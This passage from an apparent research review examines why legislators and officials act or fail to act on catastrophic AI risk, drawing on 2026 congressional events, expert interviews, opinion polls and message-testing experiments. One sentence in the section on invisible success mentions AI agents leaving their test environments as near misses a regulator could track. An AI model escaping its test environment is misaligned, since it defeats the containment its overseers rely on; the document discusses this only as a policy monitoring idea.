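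Knowledge is another possible explanation. Three of the members the January analysis rated most concerned about safety have some technical training. Bill Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Beyer was studying for a master's in machine learning at 75. All three are Democrats, so their concern could come from their knowledge, their politics, or a curiosity that led them to study AI. Greater knowledge may not bring the parties together. Kahan and his colleagues found that, on climate change, the Americans with the most scientific knowledge were the most divided by values.

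If Trump changed his position, that would be the clearest test of party cues. Amram thinks this could happen, because the president has never been strongly committed to particular policies. If Republicans who had dismissed catastrophic risk began calling it urgent within weeks of it, and nothing else had happened, loyalty would explain their shift better than values. For now, Congress remains divided about whether to act as well as how, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

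### Policy specialists and European officials

Legislators depend on advisers to explain AI, and the advisers have gaps in their knowledge too. Weichert and colleagues interviewed 15 scientists and engineers who had moved into policy roles in American government and nonprofit organisations. They generally knew about efforts to govern AI in their own fields but had limited knowledge of the main frameworks and regulations. Many also thought the United States lagged behind comparable countries in regulating AI. The interviews took place before October 2023 and focused on ethics policies rather than catastrophic risk. They suggest that technical training alone doesn't give advisers a broad knowledge of AI policy, though 15 people are too few to show how common the problem is.

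European specialists surveyed in mid-2024 were more concerned about powerful companies than about powerful AI systems. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) invited 203 people, and 29 responded over two rounds. Most were academics or worked for think tanks and campaign groups, and only about five in each round were policymakers from the European Commission or Parliament. The researchers used a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that aims to bring out disagreements instead of producing a consensus.

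In the first round, four of the 22 participants (18 percent) expected AI's risks to society over the next two decades to be "extreme", the highest point on a five-point scale. The median answer was one step lower, "significant". Several participants wrote that they worried more about near-term and medium-term harms than about existential risk. When all participants were asked to choose up to three main risks to democratic societies, 55 percent chose the concentration of power in AI companies, but only 23 percent chose the safety and security of advanced AI. In a separate ranking of seven emerging issues, misalignment and the safety of advanced models came fourth.

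About 81 percent of them also thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. Nearly half wanted severe restrictions on larger and more capable models because of safety concerns, but only 9 percent thought such restrictions were likely within a few years.

The Americans put misuse first and the Europeans put the power of AI companies first, but this may reflect differences between the studies rather than nationality. IST asked security practitioners about national security, while Ojanen and colleagues asked mostly academics and think-tank staff about democracy. The Americans also answered two years later, just after Anthropic had announced Mythos.

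## Why leaders who accept the risk may still not act

Most of the European specialists who wanted severe restrictions on AI did not expect governments to impose them soon. Climate policy has a similar gap between belief and action. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) points out that senior climate officials have long accepted the science, so the puzzle is why they don't act decisively on it.

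### Sixteen policymakers, before ChatGPT

Nathan and Hyams, who work at the University of Warwick, interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020 about catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and the others worked for companies or civil society groups. The researchers began with contacts they trusted and followed up their suggestions, which gave them access to some very senior people. In interviews of 30 to 80 minutes, they asked about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years and the obstacles to dealing with them. They then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into four themes:

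- scepticism: existing policies were inadequate, and governments would probably improve them only after a disaster
- realism: rivalry between states, short-term incentives and overworked officials all stood in the way
- influence: individuals could still make a difference, especially by choosing the right words while an issue was new
- governance outside government: companies, funders, investors and scientists offered the most promising routes to change

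In late 2019, a senior epidemiologist who had advised governments said that the United States had rethought its security only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The epidemiologist feared that, in the same way, the need to prepare for pandemics would become obvious only after a disaster, when it was "too late". Covid-19 began spreading around the world within months.

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, interviewers asked a specialist in British research policy about threats from future technology. The specialist soon turned to the pandemic's practical lessons, such as keeping programmes small, flexible and close to central government. Nathan and Hyams noticed this shift from threats to solvable tasks in several interviews and called it a "problem-solving mindset". It helps officials get things done, but it can easily lead them to stop discussing a danger that no existing programme could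 prevent.

Another interviewee blamed a lack of time, comparing lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs". Vocabulary also caused trouble. A health ministry that asks the treasury for money for "preparedness" will have to explain what that means and what return it brings. One interviewee thought that talk of global catastrophe "scares" senior leaders and suggested saying "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that in three to five years people could tell a four-star general they work on existential risk without looking like a "doomsday prepper".

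Action didn't always depend on what a leader believed. One interviewee had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress, and together they changed a few words in a directive so that a significant amount of money would go to ethics research. The interviewee said the member didn't care about the issue or understand it.

Interviews with sixteen people found through contacts can't show how common these views are. The interviewees mostly explained why other people failed to act, and they identified no new obstacles in how individual policymakers think. That may be because there are none, or because people rarely notice their own biases.

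Fear of ridicule is probably a weaker reason for silence than it was in 2020, though it hasn't disappeared. IST's survey of security officials asked about human extinction, and a retired general co-wrote its foreword. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that when journalists asked John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, in September 2026 whether AI was an existential threat, he said it posed "some potential consequential risks". But President Trump called warnings of such a threat a hoax, and a senior House Democrat criticised Jacob Coxon's prediction only anonymously.

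### Whose job is it?

For a companion study, *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 15 researchers and technologists, about half of them in AI and half in biotechnology. Many mainly wanted to understand and build things. One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing" and would have preferred not to think about it at all. Another interviewee said that computer scientists knew someone would have to create laws and institutions to control what they were building, but thought of it as "somebody else's job".

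Interviewees often described themselves as exceptions among indifferent colleagues. Nathan and Hyams could not tell whether researchers care more about policy than they admit to one another, or whether those who care were more willing to give an interview. They also found that people tended to worry about a neighbouring field, where they had little influence, and to neglect the early choices in their own.

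The policymakers in the first study placed much of their hope in people outside government, while some of the researchers expected governments to build the institutions. In September 2026, AI executives and politicians also looked to each other to act. The executives asked for government restraints, and House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that companies could "self-police" and should slow down if they wanted to, Roll Call reported. Each side had a valid reason to look to the other, since a company can't bind its rivals, and Johnson, who said he had never used a chatbot, told reporters that Congress was "not the expert on this subject".

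Sharing responsibility among more bodies can make it less likely that any of them acts. Game theorists study this as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that any one of N bodies could provide a safeguard at a cost of c, and that the safeguard would be worth b to each of them. If they can't coordinate and all follow the same strategy, then in equilibrium

chance that nobody acts = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

In the volunteer's dilemma, a model in which a safeguard needs only one body to act, the chance that nobody acts grows with the number of bodies that could. If the cost of acting is a tenth of the benefit, that chance is 1 percent with two bodies and about 8 percent with ten. The model assumes that everyone agrees the safeguard would work, which is not true of AI. Still, this result is one reason to make a single agency responsible.

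### Limits of attention and worry

A minister has limited time, and some psychologists think she also has a "finite pool of worry", so that when one concern grows, others shrink. Weber used this idea to help explain why people often neglect climate change.

The evidence that one worry crowds out another is weaker than the evidence that leaders lack time. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. A minister in a crisis may therefore be as worried about AI as before but have no time to act. However, nobody seems to have run the same test on ministers.

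Congress was short of time in September 2026. The Senate had just returned from a five-week break, and several Republican senators told Roll Call that their weekly policy lunch on 15 September did not cover AI regulation in depth. House leaders gave no sign that they would stay in session beyond that week to work on AI. On 15 September, the House was preparing to vote on legislation about how data centres affect electricity bills, which voters notice every month.

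Attention alone does not produce a law, though. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, made AI a priority and held a series of meetings on it. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that doing much of this work in private was a mistake. In 2024 a bipartisan group he formed recommended that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but ABC News reports that little followed.

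### Doubts that anything would work

Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, pointed out to reporters that Congress had not passed a budget or dealt with election security, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" His colleague John Kennedy said passing an AI bill would be "impossible" before the November elections and probably also in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

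Such doubts can mislead leaders even when they are accurate. Suppose a bill would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people from 5 to 4 percent, and a month of one senator's work would raise the bill's chance of passing from 2 to 3 percent. The bill would almost certainly fail anyway, so the month would feel wasted. But the senator's work would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, saving 1,000 lives on average. The doubts can also be self-fulfilling, because nobody works on a bill that every senator expects to fail.

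Rivalry with China can make a leader who accepts the risk think that restraint would increase it. Johnson said America would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium. Suppose a senator puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent if American companies lead under today's rules, 3 percent if they lead under strict rules and 8 percent if Chinese companies lead. She thinks China currently has a 20 percent chance of taking the lead.

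| What she expects strict rules to do | China's chance of leading | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No strict rules | 20% | 5.6% |
| Slow American companies slightly | 30% | 4.5% |
| Slow American companies a great deal | 60% | 6.0% |

With these numbers, she should support strict rules unless she expects them to raise China's chance of leading above 52 percent. Two senators who agree completely about the danger of AI could therefore vote differently because they disagree about China. The calculation leaves out a possible agreement with Beijing, which would make restraint look better. She would also have little reason to oppose measures that hardly slow anyone down, such as a duty to report incidents. Thune mentioned the race with China too but still thought guardrails on the most advanced models made sense.

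### Success that nobody can see

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that AI policy is unusually hard to make because many of its advocates literally believe the technology could end the world. He thinks they often don't realise how strange this sounds. He imagines a senior policymaker who starts her day thinking about a war in Europe, inflation, conflict between America and China, and planned attacks on the public. A young expert then tells her that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone may die unless she makes it her priority. The companies building it are largely outside her control.

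Even if an elected leader follows an expert's advice and it works, she will have prevented a disaster that few people expected and most had never heard of. Voters can't thank her for it, and she can't be sure she prevented anything. When she goes back to the expert, he tells her that her policies were the minimum needed to buy time and that the danger has since grown.

Clark's company builds the technology, so he has an interest in explaining why governments haven't controlled it, though he says he isn't excusing them. His argument also applies to other kinds of prevention. Nobody can name the passengers saved by an aviation rule, but aviation regulators can check whether crashes become rarer. An AI regulator could similarly track near misses, such as agents leaving their test environments. This would give policymakers some of the feedback Clark thinks they lack, but fewer near misses would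 not prove that a catastrophe had become less likely.

### Do politicians reason better than citizens?

Elected politicians were at least as prone to common decision errors as citizens in one study, even though they make difficult decisions for a living. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of citizens. The politicians were more likely to keep investing in a project because they had already spent money on it, and to stay with whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo.

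People's attitude to risk also depends strongly on wording. In the best-known test of this kind, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option. But when the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, as 400 people certainly dying or a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die, most people choose the gamble.

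While the United States has no federal law on AI, an attachment to the status quo would favour inaction. Once a law passed, that attachment might protect it, although it did not stop Trump from revoking Biden's order on AI safety. The framing result suggests that a politician who sees safety rules as a certain loss of America's lead may be more willing to gamble on doing without them. However, the experiment did not include AI, and politicians in office have staff and colleagues who may catch their mistakes.

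Politicians also misread evidence that conflicts with their views. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians simple figures comparing public and private providers of services. The politicians were more likely to misinterpret the figures when the correct interpretation contradicted their views on privatisation. Those who saw more evidence relied more on their existing attitudes, although the researchers had expected more evidence to overcome this bias.

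Even a large number of reports may therefore do little to persuade a senator who has already decided that AI catastrophe is a hoax. The Danish politicians had probably held their views on privatisation for years, while many members of Congress said nothing substantial about AI until recently. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees thought influence was possible mainly before political positions had "crystallised". Views on AI in Congress increasingly follow party lines, so that period may be ending.

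### Congress after the September warnings

On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon's resignation, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The bill, which Thune was working on with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have required companies to guard against catastrophic risks and accept federal oversight. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full chamber by 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

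The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. After a meeting with Trump, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A later deadline gave them until 31 December to hire outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Trump had dismissed the risk as a hoax only weeks before the agreement, so he took some action without accepting the danger, at least in public.

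The November elections gave Democrats control of the Senate from January. In a letter on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper complained to his party's leaders that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked them to consider a select committee on AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Such a committee would respond directly to the shortage of attention. Senator Ben Ray Luján had already called for one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper also expected the committee to help voters see Democrats as the party to trust on AI, so his motives included winning elections.

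*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
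| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside companies | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The original FRONTIER Act had a Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The revised version would not suspend state laws and has no Republican co-sponsor, though Trahan was still talking to Obernolte. The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

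Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told reporters in September that Congress never does anything until it has "a holy heck moment". That matches what the epidemiologist told Nathan and Hyams in 2019. Washington responded quickly to the 2008 financial crisis and to Covid-19, but only after the damage had begun. Waiting for similar damage from AI would be useless if the first disaster were a permanent loss of control. The prediction that governments act only after a disaster has held for federal law so far, although three months is a short time to pass a law. It fits the drafting of bills less well, because legislators wrote much stronger proposals without any catastrophe.

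Congress may also fail to act because the members who accept the risk lack the power to pass a law. Johnson, who controlled the House's agenda, said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, so his inaction was consistent with his stated view. Many of the most alarmed members were Democrats, who were in the minority. Even in January, Democrats will hold at most 56 Senate seats by Hickenlooper's count, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The president can also veto any bill that passes.

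### Reasonable doubt about the remedies

Leaders who see the danger may also hesitate because they doubt the proposed solutions. Some opposition to the Senate talks in September fits this explanation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical of the talks because the negotiations might let the industry police itself. Many of these critics took catastrophic risk very seriously. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

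Legislators disagreed about who should control a "kill switch". Kennedy's bill would leave it under companies' control, while a bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Someone might reasonably reject the first because a company would hesitate to shut down its own product, and the second because officials might shut down a safe one. A person might also think the risk is real but small enough to accept, as some security officials in IST's survey did.

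Waiting for a better law can be sensible if that law is likely enough to pass. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent over the next year and 9 percent after that. A hasty law would cut both figures by a quarter, leaving a total of 7.5 percent. A careful law that took a year to write would halve only the later risk, leaving 5.5 percent. If Congress can pass only one law and the careful one is certain to pass, it should wait. But if the careful law has only a 50 percent chance of passing, the expected total is 7.75 percent, and the hasty law is slightly better. Legislators who could improve a hasty law later would have even less reason to wait.

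Doubts about remedies can also be an excuse. A senator who accepts the danger but objects to every bill should at least be able to say what she would vote for or what evidence would settle her doubts. She should also find it easier to support incident reporting and independent tests, which produce such evidence, than a ban on superintelligence. If she opposes reporting and testing too, and gives no reason specific to them, her objections to the stronger bills probably don't explain her inaction.

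## Public opinion and its pull on politicians

Politicians have a reason to find out what voters think about AI, whatever they believe themselves, but the polls are confusing. In 2026, between 27 and 84 percent of Americans seemed to take the danger of a catastrophe seriously, depending on the poll question. Yet in June only 6 percent of voters listed AI among their top two issues.

### Five polls on catastrophe

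Advocacy groups published two of the polls in the table below, Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey* (2025) and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents the third, which the magazine The Argument ran. The other two came after the warnings of September 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll that began five days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed later that month, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives its dates and sample size.

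| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress | 6–11 September 2025, 2,000 adults | Whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years | 63% yes |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Whether the risk of losing control of AI is serious and Congress should ensure that it is addressed | 84% agree |
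| Politico | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | How concerned people are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent could answer all five questions consistently. She could say that AI might be dangerous, the risk of losing control is serious, the risk to humanity is moderate and she is somewhat concerned, but she would not call extinction likely. The gap between 27 and 84 percent therefore doesn't mean that voters contradict themselves.

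Two of the polls produced the same figure, 63 percent, for different claims. Demand Progress gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples of dangerous uses, so a person who worried only about blackmail would say yes. In Politico's poll, 17 percent called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes all three groups as afraid, but a person can think a risk is moderate without fearing it.

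The highest figure comes from a statement with two parts. A voter who doubted that loss of control was a serious risk but still wanted Congress to look into it had to accept or reject both parts together. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters give them, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

Because the questions differ, the polls can't show whether the September warnings made more people expect a catastrophe. Answers to two broader questions can be compared over time. An earlier release from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. In late September it was 53 percent. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society,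 up from 36 percent in August. The margin of error was 3 points, so that rise could be due to chance. General opinion of AI had worsened well before the warnings and barely moved after them, though concern about extinction in particular may have grown more.

### How the alternatives change the answer

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters' support for banning more powerful AI until research proves it safe depended heavily on the alternative offered, so a campaigner could truthfully cite either high or low support. The ban was chosen by 63 percent when the alternative was no regulation, but by only 21 percent when it was mandatory safety standards.

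Polls about a pause differ in the same way. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe. In Politico's poll, 48 percent preferred a pause and 31 percent preferred continued development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Support for stopping looks lower after the September warnings than the year before. The extra options are a more likely explanation than a change of mind, since alarming warnings should have raised support.

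Asking people to choose between two worries can also hide how common one of them is. Most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). But when Quinnipiac asked whether autonomous AI agents or people using AI to harm humanity concerned them more, 33 percent chose the agents and 52 percent chose the people. The security officials in IST's survey also put misuse first.

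### How much voters care

Most voters who expect an AI catastrophe do not treat it as a leading political issue. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction was likely, but 25 percent both thought so and left AI out of their top two issues. About 2 percent expected extinction and listed AI. Another 4 percent listed AI but did not expect extinction, and they probably had different worries, such as jobs.

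The poll's figures don't establish its headline claim that these voters "don't care". A voter struggling to pay her rent might rank the cost of living first, health care second and AI third. She might also think extinction is likely but centuries away, or that Congress can do nothing about it.

Measures of salience also depend on the question. In October, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes reports that 85 percent named the economy, 69 percent health care, 64 percent the war with Iran and 35 percent AI. Respondents could name several issues, so the poll does not show that AI's importance had risen from 6 to 35 percent since June.

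Gallup (2026) uses a harder test, asking "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without offering a list. In May, 37 percent mentioned any economic problem, and 15 percent mentioned the cost of living. If even the economy scores so much lower when people have to think of it themselves, very few people could mention an issue that 35 percent pick from a list.

Voters rank AI well below household costs. In *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, Sanders and Catalini (2026) report that about eight in ten registered voters wanted the next Congress to make lowering the cost of living a high priority. About four in ten said the same of new AI laws, and about as many said it of investigating the Trump administration. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation has been the public's most important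 issue for four years.

When voters think about AI, they often have more everyday harms in mind than extinction. In an April Fox News poll, 63 percent said AI hurts privacy and 56 percent said it hurts job creation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Quinnipiac found that 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their own community. In Gallup's October survey, 30 percent of registered voters rated data centre construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47 percent for Iran.

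Lakshya Jain argues that AI's dangers remain theoretical to voters until they see effects in their own lives. According to Jain, voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Weber gives a similar explanation for why climate change alarmed so few people. Jain expects opinion to move quickly once a danger becomes real.

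### The public and the experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports two surveys that the Pew Research Center conducted in 2024, one of 5,410 American adults and one of 1,013 experts found through AI conferences. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. About half of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI, but only 15 percent of the experts did. Similar shares of the two groups, 58 percent of the public and 56 percent of the experts, worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

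People who speak at AI conferences have usually chosen careers in AI, so the gap may reflect enthusiasm as much as knowledge. The questions were also about AI's overall effects, not the chance of a catastrophe.

Public and expert views on extinction can only be compared across separate surveys that asked different questions. In Politico's poll, 17 percent of the public thought the destruction of humanity "almost certain", while most of the security officials in IST's survey put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Experts and the public seem closer on the pace of development. More than half of the AI researchers surveyed in autumn 2026 wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced AI, as did 77 percent of the public in Quinnipiac's poll.

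Using AI doesn't seem to stop the public from worrying about it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48 percent of daily AI users are worried about the technology.

### What politicians know about their voters

Politicians learn about public opinion from polls, letters, meetings, their staff and campaign donors, and these sources can mislead them. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 American politicians to estimate their constituents' views on nine issues, such as gun control. State-level politicians from both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the larger errors. One possible reason is that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators.

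If politicians make the same mistake about AI, they will underestimate support for regulation, particularly among Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 77 percent of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation. Rutgers found a smaller majority, 57 percent, who wanted AI strictly regulated. However, the 2018 study did not cover AI, and nobody seems to have asked legislators to estimate their voters' views on it. Quinnipiac found 86 percent support nationally for independent safety standards, even if these slow development. A researcher could ask members of Congress what share of their constituents support such standards on the same terms, and compare the answers with local polls.

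The nearest direct evidence comes from April 2026, when Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Inflation was in the top three for 93 percent of the staffers, and AI and data centres for 6 percent. The sample was probably small, since Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) surveyed only 85 people, and 6 percent of 85 is about five.

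The staffers seem to have judged AI's rank correctly, but they might still be wrong about what voters want done about AI. Only 11 percent of the staffers thought Congress was likely to pass a federal framework for AI before the end of its term, according to Punchbowl News.

A politician can have an electoral reason to oppose strict rules even when she knows that most voters want them. Suppose 80 percent of a senator's voters support a safety bill, but only 1 in 100 of them would change their vote over it. Another 15 percent oppose the bill because they fear for jobs at a local data centre, and 1 in 10 of them would change their vote. By backing the bill, she could gain 0.8 percent of the electorate and lose 1.5 percent. *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* (Janssen, 2026) describes campaign spending by rival technology groups, which could add to the pressure.

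Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said that neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking AI's risks seriously enough.

### Who follows whom?

Politicians' statements in September can't have been a reaction to most of the polls about the warnings, because those polls came later. By 11 September, Janssen had reported that many politicians wanted immediate action, and Politico's polling did not start until the 13th. On 16 September, Common Dreams reported Politico's results together with Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes", but Van Hollen had already questioned OpenAI about the break-in six days earlier, before the polling began.

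Legislators may instead have been responding to how they guessed voters would react to Coxon's posts. That would still be public opinion influencing leaders, but it is hard to distinguish from legislators being sincerely alarmed by the posts.

There is also evidence that voters follow leaders, at least in how they feel about AI. Rutgers found that 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, those figures were 44 percent for Democrats and 56 percent for Republicans, while confidence among the public as a whole had hardly changed. The most obvious change between those dates is that Donald Trump became president and embraced the AI industry. But some Democrats may have lost confidence because they disliked how his administration handled AI, not because they took cues from their own leaders.

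Trump's influence looks weaker on the question of catastrophe. Although he had been playing down fears that AI would destroy humanity, 60 percent of his 2024 voters in Politico's poll saw at least a moderate risk of it, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters. His voters might have been more worried if he had not played down the risk, or many may not have known his position.

AI company leaders might have moved opinion too, since 69 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news about companies calling for slower development. About half of the respondents in Politico's poll thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. This level of belief is surprising, given that 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in AI leaders. Perhaps many people who doubt that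 companies will behave responsibly readily believe them when they admit to danger.

The simplest explanation for September is that politicians and voters were reacting to the same break-ins and warnings. Politicians changed what they said within days, while the public's general view of AI hardly changed. To distinguish between the three explanations, researchers would need to question the same legislators and voters repeatedly and check whose views changed first.

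Public opinion influenced party strategy more clearly later in the autumn. In July, the Pew Research Center (2026) had found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, so both parties still had voters to win. Quinnipiac University Poll's later *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. Senator John Hickenlooper's November letter openly treated public opinion as a reason to act, presenting voters' trust as one benefit of a select committee on AI.

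## What tests of messages show

People who warn politicians and the public about catastrophic AI risk disagree about how to describe it. Some talk about extinction, others about jobs or a break-in that has already happened. Researchers can compare these messages by assigning them to people at random, so that differences in the answers come from the message and not from who chose to read it. They have rarely done this with people in power, and most of the evidence comes from online surveys of ordinary Americans.

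### Do warnings of extinction displace other worries?

Critics often object that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 participants through Prolific, a website that supplies volunteers for research. Of these, 1,500 lived in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions on one topic, which was extinction, present harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content rather than tone.

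The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
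| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants still considered more likely than existential ones. That concern fell by 0.42 points in the second experiment, as it would if the headlines were a distraction, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been chance.

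These results describe what individuals think just after reading headlines. A person can rate two dangers as very serious, but the time a committee spends on superintelligence can't also go to biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction diverts institutions' money and attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that critics who think it does would need to show several things, including that such talk increased investment in AI and that the investment then drew attention away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT led to more investment and the investment led to more worry about extinction.

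### Should campaigners lead with nearer harms?

Even if extinction warnings don't weaken people's other concerns, they could be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should start with harms that people can relate to their own lives. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking for the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

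This method ranks messages but doesn't measure how well any of them works. For example, 30 in 100 people might sign a petition after reading about jobs, 29 after reading about children and 28 after reading about extinction. If everyone ranked the messages in that order, extinction would lose every comparison despite producing almost as many signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they call extinction messages ineffective. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a badly written extinction message could have done the same for extinction.

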